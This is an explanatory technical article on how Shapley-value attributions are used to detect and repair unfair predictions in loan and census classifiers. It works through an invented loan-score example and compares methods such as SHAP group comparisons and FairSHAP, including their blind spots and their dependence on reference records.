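# Using Shapley values to find and neutralise the features behind unfair predictions

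## Unfair predictions and Shapley values

Machine-learning models that screen loan applicants, job candidates or defendants can give different predictions for people who differ only in sex or race, even when nobody intended it. Some repairs use the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its partners. They divide a prediction, or a measure of its unfairness, among the inputs that produced it, and then alter the inputs with the largest shares.

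The models are classifiers, which use patterns from past cases with known outcomes to sort new cases into classes, such as applicants who will repay a loan and applicants who will not. A classifier usually computes a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means a better chance of the favourable class. Whoever runs it picks a cut-off, and people at or above the cut-off get the loan. The inputs, such as income and job history, are called features. A protected attribute, often written A in this literature, is a characteristic such as sex or race that the decision should not depend on.

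The protected characteristics vary by law. American consumer credit falls under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which covered only sex and marital status when Congress passed it in 1974. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), sets out the longer list in force since 1976, which adds race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith exercise of certain consumer rights.

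Predictions may be unfair because the training data record the prejudices of the people who made earlier decisions. Bian (2023), in *Improving Fairness with Ensemble Combination*, points out that they can be unfair even when the data are clean, since an algorithm that minimises its total error can serve a large group better than a small one. Deleting the column that holds the protected attribute often fails to solve the problem, because other features act as proxies, carrying information about the attribute that the classifier can still use. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, gives this as the reason why such deletion, known as "fairness through unawareness", does not deliver equal treatment.

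### A loan score

A small invented example makes the rest easier to follow. A lender's classifier uses four yes-or-no features. I is 1 for an applicant with a high income, G is 1 for a gap in employment, P is 1 for part-time work, and A is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. The score is

f = 0.5 + 0.2I − 0.1G − 0.05P − (1 − A)(0.1G + 0.05P + 0.15GP)

Every term except the last applies equally to men and women. The last term is zero for men and for women with neither an employment gap nor part-time work. For other women, it doubles the deduction for whichever of these they have, and subtracts a further 0.15 if they have both.

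Suppose a woman has a high income, an employment gap and part-time work, so that I = G = P = 1. The common terms add up to 0.55 and the last term subtracts 0.30, so she scores 0.25. The lender compares her with a man who has the same high income but no gap and no part-time work. He is her matched reference, a record taken from the other group because it resembles hers. He scores 0.70, which is 0.45 more than she does.

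### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Under American law, that score might involve disparate treatment or disparate impact. *Fair Lending*, by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, defines both. Disparate treatment occurs when a lender treats an applicant differently on a prohibited basis such as sex. Nobody has to show prejudice or a conscious intent to discriminate; the difference in treatment is enough unless a credible, nondiscriminatory reason explains it. Disparate impact occurs when a lender applies a neutral-looking policy to everyone and it burdens one protected group more heavily.

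The loan score can produce both. Its last term is disparate treatment, because the same employment gap lowers a woman's score by 0.20 and a man's by 0.10. The ordinary deduction of 0.1 for a gap applies equally to men and women, but it will lower women's scores more on average if more women than men have gaps.

Disparate impact is not automatically unlawful, since a lender may be able to justify the policy. Its legal status in credit is also disputed. The OCC still describes an unjustified disparate impact as a violation of ECOA, but the CFPB decided in April 2026 that the act does not authorise disparate impact claims. Two organisations sued over that rule in October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from the National Consumer Law Center, which helps to represent them. The dispute does not concern the ban on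 disparate treatment. Some supporters of the rule told the CFPB that this ban already covers creditors who deliberately use a proxy for a protected attribute.

Computer scientists use "disparate impact" and "disparate treatment" more loosely than lawyers do. Ferrara ties disparate impact to outcomes and disparate treatment to the process behind them, which is close to the legal sense. Bian (2025), in *FairSHAP*, applies "disparate treatment" to any difference in approval rates among equally qualified people, and a rule that does not use sex can produce such a difference. The discussion below uses the legal sense.

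### Three measures of unfairness

Two of the common measures compare groups. Write ŷ for the classifier's decision and y for the true outcome, with 1 as the favourable value of each. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the groups' rates of favourable decisions:

|P(ŷ = 1 | A = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | A = 1)|

The equal opportunity gap is the same difference, counted only among people whose true outcome is favourable, which here means applicants who would repay:

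|P(ŷ = 1 | A = 0, y = 1) − P(ŷ = 1 | A = 1, y = 1)|

Discriminative risk looks at one person at a time. It is the distance the score moves when only the protected attribute changes:

|f(x, A=0) − f(x, A=1)|

Here x stands for the person's other features, which stay fixed. Bian first defined the measure in 2023 as the fraction of people in a dataset whose decision changes. The version that uses scores comes from the *FairSHAP* paper.

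The three measures can give very different results. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the lender, all with high incomes. Ten of the men and 40 of the women have both an employment gap and part-time work, and the others have neither. With a cut-off of 0.6, the lender approves 90 men and 60 women, so the demographic parity gap is 0.30. Suppose also that 70 applicants of each sex would repay, and that the lender rejects 7 of those men and 14 of those women. It then approves 90% of the men who would repay and 80% of the women who would, so the equal opportunity gap is 0.10.

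Removing the last term from the formula takes sex out of the score and raises the forty women from 0.25 to 0.55, which is still below the cut-off. The lender approves the same people as before and both gaps are unchanged, even though the disparate treatment is gone. With a cut-off of 0.5, however, the original formula approves all of the men and 60 of the women, a gap of 0.40, and the sex-blind formula approves everybody.

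Discriminative risk does reflect the change. Under the original formula it is 0.30 for each of the fifty applicants with a gap and part-time work, including the men, because such a man's score would drop from 0.55 to 0.25 if the record gave his sex as female. It is zero for the other 150, so the average is 0.075. Under the sex-blind formula it is zero for everyone. The older yes-or-no version would have detected all fifty cases at a cut-off of 0.5 but none at 0.6, because 0.25 and 0.55 would then both mean rejection.

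Discriminative risk cannot detect unfairness that arises through features other than the protected attribute, so Bian treats a risk of zero as necessary but not sufficient for fairness. *Towards a Measure of Individual Fairness for Deep Learning* (2020) describes the same problem with a closely related measure, prediction sensitivity. A model can have low sensitivity because it ignores the protected attribute, yet still produce unfair outcomes by relying on something correlated with it. In that paper's preliminary experiments, however, the models with unfair group outcomes tended to use the protected attribute itself. This limitation may therefore matter less than expected on some datasets, though it would be risky to count on that.

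The group gaps can also miss unequal treatment. A model might favour women on one feature and penalise them on another, and Ferrara notes that the two effects can cancel, leaving approval rates equal.

There is a mathematical link between the individual measure and the group measure. In the *FairSHAP* paper Bian proves that if the other features have the same distribution in both groups, the demographic parity gap cannot exceed the average discriminative risk. If the distributions differ, the bound (for the gap in average scores) becomes

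gap ≤ smaller group average of discriminative risk + TV

where the first term takes the average risk within each group and keeps the lower one, and TV is the total variation distance between the groups. That distance is the largest difference between the two groups' probabilities for any set of feature values. In the loan example it is 0.30, because 40% of the women and 10% of the men have both an employment gap and part-time work.

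The bound also covers a rule that outputs 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The sex-blind formula becomes such a rule with a cut-off of 0.6. Its discriminative risk is then zero, TV is 0.30, and the actual demographic parity gap is also 0.30, the largest the bound allows. A repair that reduces discriminative risk to zero may therefore still leave a large gap.

### The repair in outline

Bian's *FairSHAP* uses Shapley values to decide which training data to change. It pairs each person in the training data with a matched reference from the other group and computes a Shapley value for each of the person's features. These values divide up discriminative risk among the features, instead of the score. If a feature's Shapley value reaches a threshold T, 0.05 by default, *FairSHAP* replaces the person's value for that feature with the reference's. It does this for both groups in turn, so men's records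 take values from women's records and the reverse. The developer then trains a new classifier on the edited data.

Every one of these steps depends on the Shapley value picking out the right features.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1951 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its players, given what every smaller group of them would have earned. If the players join one at a time, each can be credited with the change in earnings when they join. A player's Shapley value is the average of this credit over every possible order of joining.

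Let N be the set of n players and let v(S) be the worth of a group S. The rule v is the value function. The Shapley value of player k is

φₖ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that does not contain k, including the empty one. The second bracket is k's marginal contribution, the change k makes by joining S. The first bracket is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before k. The members of S can arrive in |S|! orders, and the players after k can arrive in (n − |S| − 1)! orders.

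Exactly one way of dividing the total satisfies these four axioms together, and it is this one:

- Efficiency: the players' values add up to the worth of the whole group, v(N), less the worth of the empty group.
- Symmetry: two players who make the same contribution to every group that contains neither of them get the same value.
- Dummy player: a player who never changes the worth of any group gets zero.
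- Additivity: if a game is the sum of two games, each player's value is the sum of that player's values in the two.

To use this on a classifier, let the features be the players. The difficulty is to define v(S), since a classifier cannot score a record with blanks in it. The simplest solution, which Bian describes under the name Baseline Shapley, fills the blanks from a single reference record r:

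v(S) = f(features in S from x, all other features from r) − f(r)

The value v is zero when no features come from x, and it is the full difference between the two scores when all of them do. For any other subset, the classifier has to score a hybrid record that combines features from both people, and some of these hybrids may not correspond to anyone who exists. The axioms don't solve this problem, because they constrain only how to divide v once it has been chosen.

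### Dividing the shortfall of 0.45

In the loan example x is the woman and r is the matched man, so the game begins at his 0.70 and ends at her 0.25. Income is a dummy player. Both have a high income, and copying hers into his record changes nothing, so its Shapley value is zero. (High income still matters to the classifier. It adds 0.2 to both scores and so cannot explain a difference between them.)

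The remaining three features give eight records to score. The man's own record scores 0.70. His score falls to 0.60 with only her employment gap and to 0.65 with only her part-time work. Changing only his sex leaves the score at 0.70, because the last term of the formula is still zero. Combining her gap and part-time work gives 0.55, her gap and sex 0.50, and her part-time work and sex 0.60. Changing all three features produces her record, which scores 0.25.

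The table lists the six orders in which her values can replace his, and the change in score at each replacement.

| Order of replacement | Gap | Part-time | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| gap, part-time, sex | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| gap, sex, part-time | −0.10 | −0.25 | −0.10 |
| part-time, gap, sex | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| part-time, sex, gap | −0.35 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| sex, gap, part-time | −0.20 | −0.25 | 0.00 |
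| sex, part-time, gap | −0.35 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Shapley value (average) | −0.200 | −0.125 | −0.125 |

Each row adds up to −0.45, and so do the averages, as efficiency requires. Part-time work and sex tie only by coincidence. Symmetry would guarantee a tie only if the two features made the same contribution to every group, but on its own, part-time work lowers the man's score by 0.05, while sex does not change it.

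If the lender changed only the woman's sex in her record, her score would rise from 0.25 to 0.55. That is a discriminative risk of 0.30, two-thirds of the whole shortfall, whereas the Shapley value for sex is 0.125 in absolute terms. An auditor who read only the bottom row would miss this and conclude that the employment gap was the main problem and that sex mattered about as much as part-time work.

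The additivity axiom shows where the missing 0.175 went, because it lets us split the score into a part that treats everyone alike and a part that applies only to women. The common part accounts for 0.15 of the shortfall, with 0.10 assigned to the gap and 0.05 to part-time work. The women-only part accounts for the other 0.30, but it takes effect only when a woman also has a gap or part-time work. The Shapley value divides the effect of each such combination equally among the features in it, so sex receives only 0.125 of the 0.30. The remaining 0.175 goes to the gap (0.10) and part-time work (0.075). This is a defensible way to divide joint responsibility, but disparate treatment concerns what would have happened to this same applicant had she been a man. Only the two rows of the table in which sex comes last are relevant to that.

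The mismatch can also go the other way, with zero discriminative risk but a non-zero Shapley value for sex. A second woman, for example, has a high income, no employment gap and no part-time work. She scores 0.70 and would also score 0.70 if she were a man, so her discriminative risk is zero. Suppose the lender compares her with a man who has a high income, an employment gap and part-time work, and who scores 0.55. Some of the hybrid records combine her sex with his gap and part-time work, and the classifier gives those hybrids much lower scores. Putting her sex into his record first lowers the score by 0.30. The drop is 0.05 if her clean employment history has already gone in, 0.10 if her full-time status has, and zero if both have. With Shapley weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 respectively, the value for sex is −0.125.

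That is the same figure as for the first woman, whose sex cost her 0.30.

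## Choosing what to attribute: the score or the unfairness

The Shapley value for sex did not distinguish between the two women because it was a share of the difference between two people's scores, which is not the same as unfair treatment. Researchers have proposed dividing up several other quantities instead. The Shapley formula is the same for all of them. Only the value function v changes, and it determines what the Shapley values add up to and therefore what a large value means.

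### The score, compared between groups

Scott Lundberg co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced SHAP, a popular software library for computing Shapley values. In 2020 he proposed to go on attributing the score and to look for unfairness afterwards. Compute the Shapley values of every applicant, average each feature's values over the women and over the men, and subtract:

Dₖ = (average of φₖ over women) − (average of φₖ over men)

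SHAP fills in the features left blank in a record with values from many other records in the data, rather than from a matched reference, and averages the resulting scores. Each person's SHAP values add up to that person's score minus a constant. Subtracting one group's average values from the other's cancels the constant, so the Dₖ add up to the difference between the two groups' average scores.

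In *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, an article in the SHAP documentation, Lundberg tries this on 10,000 simulated loan applicants, about half of them women. Four hidden traits determine who defaults: income stability, income amount, spending restraint and consistency. The classifier has only imperfect measurements of them, namely job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments. True risk doesn't depend on sex, so a real gap between men and women must come from an error in the data or the model. The score is the predicted risk of default, so a high score is bad for the applicant. Lundberg expresses it in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p.

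With no errors in the data, he found no significant gap. He then lowered women's reported incomes by random amounts of up to $30,000. Women now looked riskier than men, and the Shapley values attributed the gap to reported income. When he instead deleted some of the women's late payments, women looked safer than men, and the Shapley values attributed the gap to late payments.

Errors in the training labels behaved differently. Lundberg cut the recorded default rate for women from 40% to 30%, but no gap appeared, because none of the four features was correlated with sex, so the classifier could not learn the error. He then added a fifth feature that was correlated with sex, a purchase score for an imaginary brand X. The classifier used it to reproduce the error in the labels, and the whole resulting gap was attributed to the purchase score, even though that score had no measurement error.

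The most useful case combined this label error with under-reported job histories for women. The two errors offset each other, leaving no measurable gap in the average score. The attributions still showed both errors, as opposite differences on the purchase score and on job history. This matters to individuals because a woman who had never shopped at brand X suffered from the error in her job history and got nothing to offset it.

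Lundberg also distinguished the two kinds of error by refitting the classifier with sex as an input. The share attributed to the purchase score moved entirely to sex, while the share attributed to job history did not change. He took this to mean that the purchase score's share came from the labels and job history's share came from the feature itself. Refitting widened the gap, so the method is useful only for diagnosis.

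Attribution can't distinguish a reporting error from a real difference in income. According to SHAP's article, reported income would have accounted for the gap in the same way if the simulated women had actually earned less. The remedies differ, because a lender can correct a faulty measurement but has to decide what to do about an accurate one.

The classifier is also part of why the results are clean. Lundberg's code limits every decision tree in it to a single split, so each tree uses one feature and the log-odds are a sum of separate effects. The loan formula has interactions, which make the attributions less clear. Among the 200 high-income applicants from before, 40 women and 10 men have both an employment gap and part-time work. The women's average score is 0.52 and the men's is 0.685, a difference of −0.165. If the blanks are filled with values from randomly chosen members of the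 200, the Shapley values attribute −0.0645 of this difference to sex, −0.0615 to the employment gap and −0.039 to part-time work. But deleting the women-only term from the formula would raise the women's average to 0.64, removing 0.12 of the difference, nearly twice the share attributed to sex.

### Equal averages and equal distributions

Lundberg compares averages. If every Dₖ is zero, the two groups must have equal average scores, but they may still fare very differently. In *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) considers whole distributions instead. A score or an attribution has parity if its distribution is the same in both groups. The thesis proves that parity of the score does not imply parity of each separate attribution, or vice versa.

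The score can lack parity even when every attribution has it, as a small model shows. Let f = X₁ − X₂, where each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other. People whose two inputs are equal belong to group 1, and everyone else belongs to group 0. Within each group, X₁ and X₂ are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each attribution has parity. But everyone in group 1 scores 0, while half of group 0 scores 1 and the other half scores −1. The average is 0 in both groups, so Lundberg's comparison would find no difference. Yet a lender that approves only scores above 0 would approve half of group 0 and nobody in group 1.

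Mougan Navarro illustrates the opposite failure with a score that is the sum of two inputs whose distributions are swapped between the groups. The score has the same distribution in both groups, but the distributions of the attributions differ.

Treating the attributions jointly does work. If no combination of a person's attributions gives any information about the person's group, the score cannot give any either. One can test this by training a second classifier to guess the group from the attributions. On American census data about income, such a classifier scored 0.74 at telling white people from people recorded as "Other", on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The condition is stricter than demographic parity, because a model can fail it while giving both groups identical scores overall. A failure therefore shows that the groups' scores arise differently, but it doesn't show that either group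 does worse.

### The demographic parity gap

Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, build the comparison between groups into the value function itself. They start by giving each person's score a sign and a weight:

g(x, a) = f(x) × (−1)ᵃ / p(a)

Here a is the person's true group, 0 for women and 1 for men, and p(a) is that group's share of the population. Women's scores count as positive and men's as negative. The value of a is fixed for each person, even when a hybrid record contains somebody else's entry for sex. The value function is

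v(S) = average over x′ of g(features in S from x, all other features from x′; a)

where x′ runs over the people in the data. Averaging feature k's Shapley values over the whole population gives Φₖ, and these obey a sum rule:

Σ Φₖ = (average of f over women) − (average of f over men)

The rule follows from efficiency. When all of a person's own features are used, the weights 1/p(a) turn an average over everybody into the difference between the two groups' averages. Every record has the same expected score when none are used, so the positive and negative weights cancel and the weighted average is zero.

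For any one person, g is the score times a constant, and multiplying a function by a constant multiplies its Shapley values by the same constant. Φₖ is therefore identical to Lundberg's Dₖ, provided both calculations use the same score and reference data. In the loan example, this method would also give shares of −0.0645, −0.0615 and −0.039.

The practical difference is the scale, because Begley and colleagues use predicted probabilities rather than log-odds. Their total is therefore the demographic parity gap of a lender that approves each applicant at random, with a probability equal to the score. Few lenders work like that. With a cut-off of 0.6, the approval gap in the loan example is 0.30, not 0.165. To divide the 0.30 among the features, one would have to replace f with the yes-or-no decisions.

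The sum rule makes unfairness harder to hide. A developer can retrain a classifier until sex gets a value of zero, as Begley and colleagues did, but the values of sex's proxies then rise, and the total falls only as much as the gap does. This is a reason to always read the values together with their sum.

The method also adapts easily to other group measures. For the equal opportunity gap, one counts only people whose true outcome is favourable and adjusts the weights to match. One can also compare men and women who are alike on some variable the decision may legitimately depend on, and divide the remaining gap among the features.

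Attributing the unfairness is much less useful for individuals, and Begley and colleagues consider the values for single people less relevant. Half of the 200 loan applicants are women, so the weight 1/p(a) is 2, and one woman's values are the attributions of her score, doubled. Doubling them doesn't make it any clearer whether her sex counted against her.

### Group shares and feature shares

Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, apply the Shapley value twice. In their first stage the players are the groups. The worth of a group is some measure of how the classifier performs on it, such as the true positive rate (the fraction of people with a favourable true outcome who also get a favourable prediction), divided by the rate that a random classifier would achieve. With two groups the formula is short:

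φ(men) = ½ [v(both) + v(men) − v(women)]

The women's share has the same formula with the two groups swapped. Subtracting it from the men's share gives v(men) − v(women), which is just the equal opportunity gap on another scale.

The second stage is more informative. It takes each group's share and divides it among the features, again with the Shapley formula. If Cₖ(men) and Cₖ(women) are feature k's parts of the two shares, then

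φ(men) − φ(women) = Σ [Cₖ(men) − Cₖ(women)]

Amri-Jouidel and colleagues tried this on the Census Income data, 48,842 records from an American census, using four features to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The men's share exceeded the women's by 0.482 (95% confidence interval 0.407 to 0.557). This corresponds to a difference of 0.241 in the true positive rate, since they took 0.5 as the random classifier's rate. Age contributed +0.430 to the 0.482, weekly working hours +0.281, education +0.067 and marital status −0.296. Every contribution except education's differed significantly from zero.

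Marital status thus narrowed the gap. If its contribution had been −0.778, it would have cancelled the other three exactly, and the classifier would have passed a test of equal opportunity even though age and working hours still favoured men. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues point out that a gap of zero never rules out such cancellation. Ruling it out requires equal rates for every subset of the features, not only for the full set.

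When choosing which features to neutralise, the sign of a feature's value matters as much as its size. A developer who neutralised the features with the largest absolute values would include marital status here, and might well widen the gap. Looking at the two groups' parts separately also helps. Age added 0.424 to the men's share and almost nothing (−0.006) to the women's, which suggests that suppressing it would close the gap mostly by making the classifier worse at recognising high-earning men. A feature that helped men and hurt women would be a better target, because neutralising it could raise the women's rate.

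These signs do not necessarily hold for other measures of unfairness. Begley and colleagues used the same census data, and in their classifier marital status substantially widened the demographic parity gap. Demographic parity counts everybody, while equal opportunity counts only people who actually earn more than 50,000 dollars. They also used twelve features instead of four and a different kind of classifier, so it is hard to know which difference matters most. To check a claim that marital status makes a classifier unfair to women, one must first specify which gap is meant.

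The sizes of the contributions are even less reliable. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues repeated the analysis with four alternatives to the Shapley value, which keep the efficiency, symmetry and additivity axioms but not the dummy-player axiom. Age accounts for 89% of the difference under the Shapley value, 54% under one of the alternatives and 170% under another. The contributions of age, working hours and marital status have the same direction under all five rules, but the direction of education's contribution depends on the rule.

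### Discriminative risk against a matched reference

A method that edits individual records, such as *FairSHAP*, needs a value for each feature of each person. Bian therefore divides discriminative risk among the features, arguing that Shapley values can explain only individual cases. Begley's value function shows that this claim is too strong, but editing records still requires individual values, because an average over all women does not identify which entries to change in one woman's record.

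Write L(x) for a person's discriminative risk and r for the matched reference. The value function is

v(S) = L(features in S from x, all other features from r) − L(r)

Bian's general version averages over several possible references and reduces to this when there is only one. The values add up to L(x) − L(r), the person's risk minus the reference's.

In the loan formula, switching sex changes only the last term, so the risk is 0.1G + 0.05P + 0.15GP. Take again the woman with an employment gap and part-time work, and the man with neither. His risk is 0. Copying her employment gap into his record raises it to 0.10, copying only her part-time work raises it to 0.05, and copying both raises it to 0.30. Copying her income or her sex has no effect at any point. That leaves two orders to average:

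employment gap: (0.10 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.175

part-time work: (0.20 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.125

The two values add up to her risk of 0.30. The table lists them with the other attributions for the loan example. A negative number in the middle columns means a lower score, and a positive number in the last column means more unfairness.

| Feature | Her score against his | Women's average score against men's | Her discriminative risk against his |
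|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Employment gap | −0.200 | −0.0615 | 0.175 |
| Part-time work | −0.125 | −0.0390 | 0.125 |
| Sex | −0.125 | −0.0645 | 0 |
| Total | −0.450 | −0.1650 | 0.300 |

The last column leaves out the ordinary deductions of 0.10 and 0.05, which also apply to men with an employment gap or part-time work. It also splits the 0.125 that sex received in the attribution of the score between the employment gap (0.075) and part-time work (0.05). Both features are well above the threshold of 0.05 in *FairSHAP*, so *FairSHAP* would flag both.

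This calculation does distinguish between the two women. The other woman, who has a clean employment history, has a risk of 0 and her reference has a risk of 0.30, so her values are −0.175 for the employment gap, −0.125 for part-time work and 0 for sex. *FairSHAP* would rightly leave her record unchanged.

### Two blind spots

The Shapley value of sex is zero for every classifier, every person and every reference because of how discriminative risk is defined. The risk compares the results with A set to 0 and with A set to 1, so it doesn't depend on the sex entered in the record. Replacing that entry with the reference's can't change the risk of any hybrid, which makes sex a dummy player. The zero doesn't mean that sex plays no part, since the risk itself measures how sensitive the classifier is to sex. The Shapley values show which other features increase that sensitivity.

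A worse failure occurs when sex affects everyone equally. Suppose that the lender's formula were

f = 0.4 + 0.1I + 0.15A

A man would score 0.15 more than a woman with the same income. With a cut-off of 0.6, the lender would approve men with high incomes, who score 0.65, and no women, since even those with high incomes score only 0.50. This is a clear case of disparate treatment. But the discriminative risk is 0.15 for every possible record, including hybrids, so v(S) = 0.15 − 0.15 = 0 for every set of features, and every Shapley value is zero. *FairSHAP* would flag nothing at any positive threshold, and the developer would retrain on the same data.

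Attributing the score works better here. A woman scores 0.15 lower than a man with the same income, and the Shapley values attribute the whole difference to sex. This is correct because the formula has no interactions to split between features.

Any risk that the person and the reference share cancels out, and the additive formula is an extreme case of this. In the original loan formula, the woman with an employment gap and part-time work has a risk of 0.30, as does a man with both. Compared with him, her values are all zero, though she would still gain 0.30 by being a man. This is more likely the closer the match, and *FairSHAP* looks for close matches.

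The scale of the score matters too. In logistic regression, a standard classifier, each feature adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. If being a man adds 1, it raises a score of 0.50 to 0.73, but a score of 0.90 to only 0.96. On the probability scale, a feature can therefore get a positive value merely because it moves an applicant's score towards the middle of the range, where sex makes the most difference. On the log-odds scale, sex makes the same difference for every applicant, so every feature gets zero.

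An easy safeguard against most of this is to compute L(x) before dividing anything among the features. In the additive example, L(x) is 0.15 for everyone, so a row of zeros beside it would be a warning rather than evidence that the model is fair.

### Which quantity suits which complaint

*On Explaining Unfairness*, a survey by Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues (2024), distinguishes individual fairness, which means treating similar people similarly, from group fairness, which means treating groups similarly. It similarly distinguishes explanations of a single prediction from explanations of a whole classifier. Most of the mistakes described above come from mixing up these categories, for example by using one woman's share of a group gap to judge her own case.

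An applicant who wants to know why she scored lower than a particular man needs an attribution of the score, with that man as the reference. If her complaint is that she would have scored higher as a man, she doesn't need an attribution. The lender can change the entry for sex and compare the two scores. The sign of the difference shows whom the classifier favours, but discriminative risk omits it because it is an absolute value. A developer can then attribute the discriminative risk to find out which features in her record trigger the different treatment.

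Complaints about groups need group measures. If the complaint is that women get fewer loans, the quantity to divide among the features is the demographic parity gap, preferably computed from decisions at the lender's actual cut-off. If the complaint is that women who would have repaid get fewer loans than men who would have, the quantity is the equal opportunity gap. Lundberg's comparison is useful earlier, when a lender suspects a problem in its data and wants to know where to look. It is worth running even if the overall gap is zero, because two errors can easily offset each other.

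Discriminative risk does not help when the only complaint is disparate impact. For the sex-blind version of the loan formula, *FairSHAP* would flag no values, however large the gap in approvals.

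## Choosing the comparison record and estimating the values

A classifier cannot score a record with blanks in it, so a comparison record, real or artificial, supplies the missing values. Every Shapley value depends on this comparison record, and the Shapley values explain how the applicant differs from it.

### Where the substitute values come from

Comparing everybody with one fixed record, such as an average applicant, takes the least computation. SHAP normally averages over many records, called the background. In *Context-aware SHAP for responsible feature selection* (2024), Vellaichamy, Sharma and colleagues note that SHAP's documentation suggests 100 randomly drawn training records, and that there has been little research on how this choice affects the results.

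The choice of comparison record can affect the Shapley values a good deal. The woman from the loan example has a high income, an employment gap and part-time work, and she scores 0.25. The table attributes her score using four different comparisons from the earlier pool of 200 applicants, in which 40 women and 10 men have both a gap and part-time work.

| Comparison | Gap | Part-time | Sex | Total |
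|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man with neither | −0.200 | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.450 |
| A man with both | 0 | 0 | −0.300 | −0.300 |
| All 200 applicants | −0.173 | −0.109 | −0.071 | −0.353 |
| The 100 men | −0.180 | −0.113 | −0.143 | −0.435 |

The share attributed to sex ranges from 0.07 to 0.30, although the woman and the classifier stay the same. It is smallest when the background is all 200 applicants, because half of them are women. Replacing her sex with the value from another woman's record changes nothing, so those records contribute zero, and restricting the background to men doubles the share. Vellaichamy and colleagues likewise explain members of the protected group against a background from the other group when they rank features by fairness.

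Vellaichamy and colleagues also give a small example in which they conclude that changing the background reverses the ranking of two features, but the apparent reversal is only rounding error. An ideal classifier for their data needs only the first feature. With correctly classified members of one class as the background, the average importances are 4.613 for the first feature and 0.785 for the second, which is the correct order. With all the data as the background, they are 0 and 5.45 × 10⁻¹⁷, probably because positive and negative values cancelled. Swapping a person with the reference reverses the sign of every Shapley value, so signed values always average to zero when the same records serve as both the people explained and the background. The example is a good reason not to average signed values in this way.

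A privileged baseline changes much less of the record. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, keeps a candidate's qualifications and replaces only the protected attributes, using the values of the group with the higher rate of favourable outcomes. The audit then measures the shift

Δ(x) = s(x) − s(x with the privileged values)

where s is the score. If sex is the only protected attribute, the shift is discriminative risk with its sign kept. For the woman above it is 0.25 − 0.55 = −0.30. The calculation takes two scorings per decision and no Shapley values.

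Barach argues against using the average candidate as the baseline, because a decision that used no protected information could still show a shift merely because the candidate's attributes differ from the average. Taken literally, this is wrong. If a scorer ignores sex, changing the entry for sex to any value leaves the score the same.

The choice does matter when the scorer uses sex. The average sex of the 200 applicants is 0.5, and with that value in her record the woman would score 0.40. Her shift would be −0.15, and that of a man with the same employment history would be +0.15. With a privileged baseline, the two shifts are −0.30 and 0. The shifts differ by 0.30 either way, but the average baseline shows only half of what the woman lost, and compares her with a record whose sex value is halfway between male and female. For auditing individual decisions, the privileged baseline is better.

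Some of Barach's results are hard to reconcile with it, though. On COMPAS, a dataset of American defendants, race is the only protected attribute, and the average shift is 0.00 points for white defendants and −1.21 for Black defendants, as expected. On Adult, the Census Income data described earlier, the protected attributes are sex, race and being over 40, and the average shift is −7.95 points for women but +7.49 for men. Men already have the privileged value for sex, so their shift must come from race or age, or from a baseline other than the one described, and Barach does not say which.

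### Matching across groups

*FairSHAP* matches each woman to the man whose features are closest to hers, and vice versa. Bian first rescales the numerical features to a standard deviation of 1 and one-hot encodes the categories, so that each occupation, for example, becomes its own yes-or-no column. The distance between two people is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences over all columns.

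The two people must also share a label, the outcome recorded in the training data. A woman who repaid her loan can only have a man who repaid as her reference. Without this rule, an edit could give a woman who defaulted the employment history of a man who repaid, and the new classifier would learn from a record that pairs his employment history with her default. The rule makes some matches worse, because the nearest man with the same label may be less similar to her than the nearest man overall. It also treats the labels as correct, even if they are biased.

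Bian's framework also allows optimal transport, which matches the two groups as a whole. Each record sends or receives a fixed weight, and the matching minimises the total distance between the groups. One man can be the nearest neighbour of any number of women, but in optimal transport he can receive only his fixed weight. A woman's weight may also be split among several men. Her Shapley values then average over all of them, but the edit copies values only from the man with the largest share, so flagging and replacing a value use slightly different comparisons. Bian works out how much computation optimal transport needs but reports no results for it.

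The two methods would treat the 200 loan applicants very differently. Under nearest-neighbour matching, each of the 40 women with a gap and part-time work is matched with one of the ten men who have both. The label rule allows this because the ten include men who would repay and men who would not. Each woman then differs from her reference only in sex, and the risk they share cancels out, as described earlier. The men also have exact matches among the women. *FairSHAP* would therefore change nothing, even though the average risk is 0.075.

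Optimal transport can match only ten of the 40 women to those ten men. It matches the other 30 to men with neither a gap nor part-time work. This is the comparison from the previous section, in which *FairSHAP* flags both features.

An exact match is thus an excellent reference for attributing the score, because it isolates the 0.30 by which sex lowers the woman's score, but it is useless for attributing discriminative risk. Exact matches are rare in real data, though close matches cause a milder form of the same problem. As matches get closer, the Shapley values shrink and fewer of them reach a fixed threshold, yet the theorem behind *FairSHAP*'s edits requires close matches.

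Bian measured the distances for 5,000 people in each of two census datasets, Adult and Census Income KDD. The table gives the averages, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Dataset | Matched pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1.56 (0.75) | 3.98 (1.51) |
| Census Income KDD | 1.95 (1.40) | 6.32 (2.02) |

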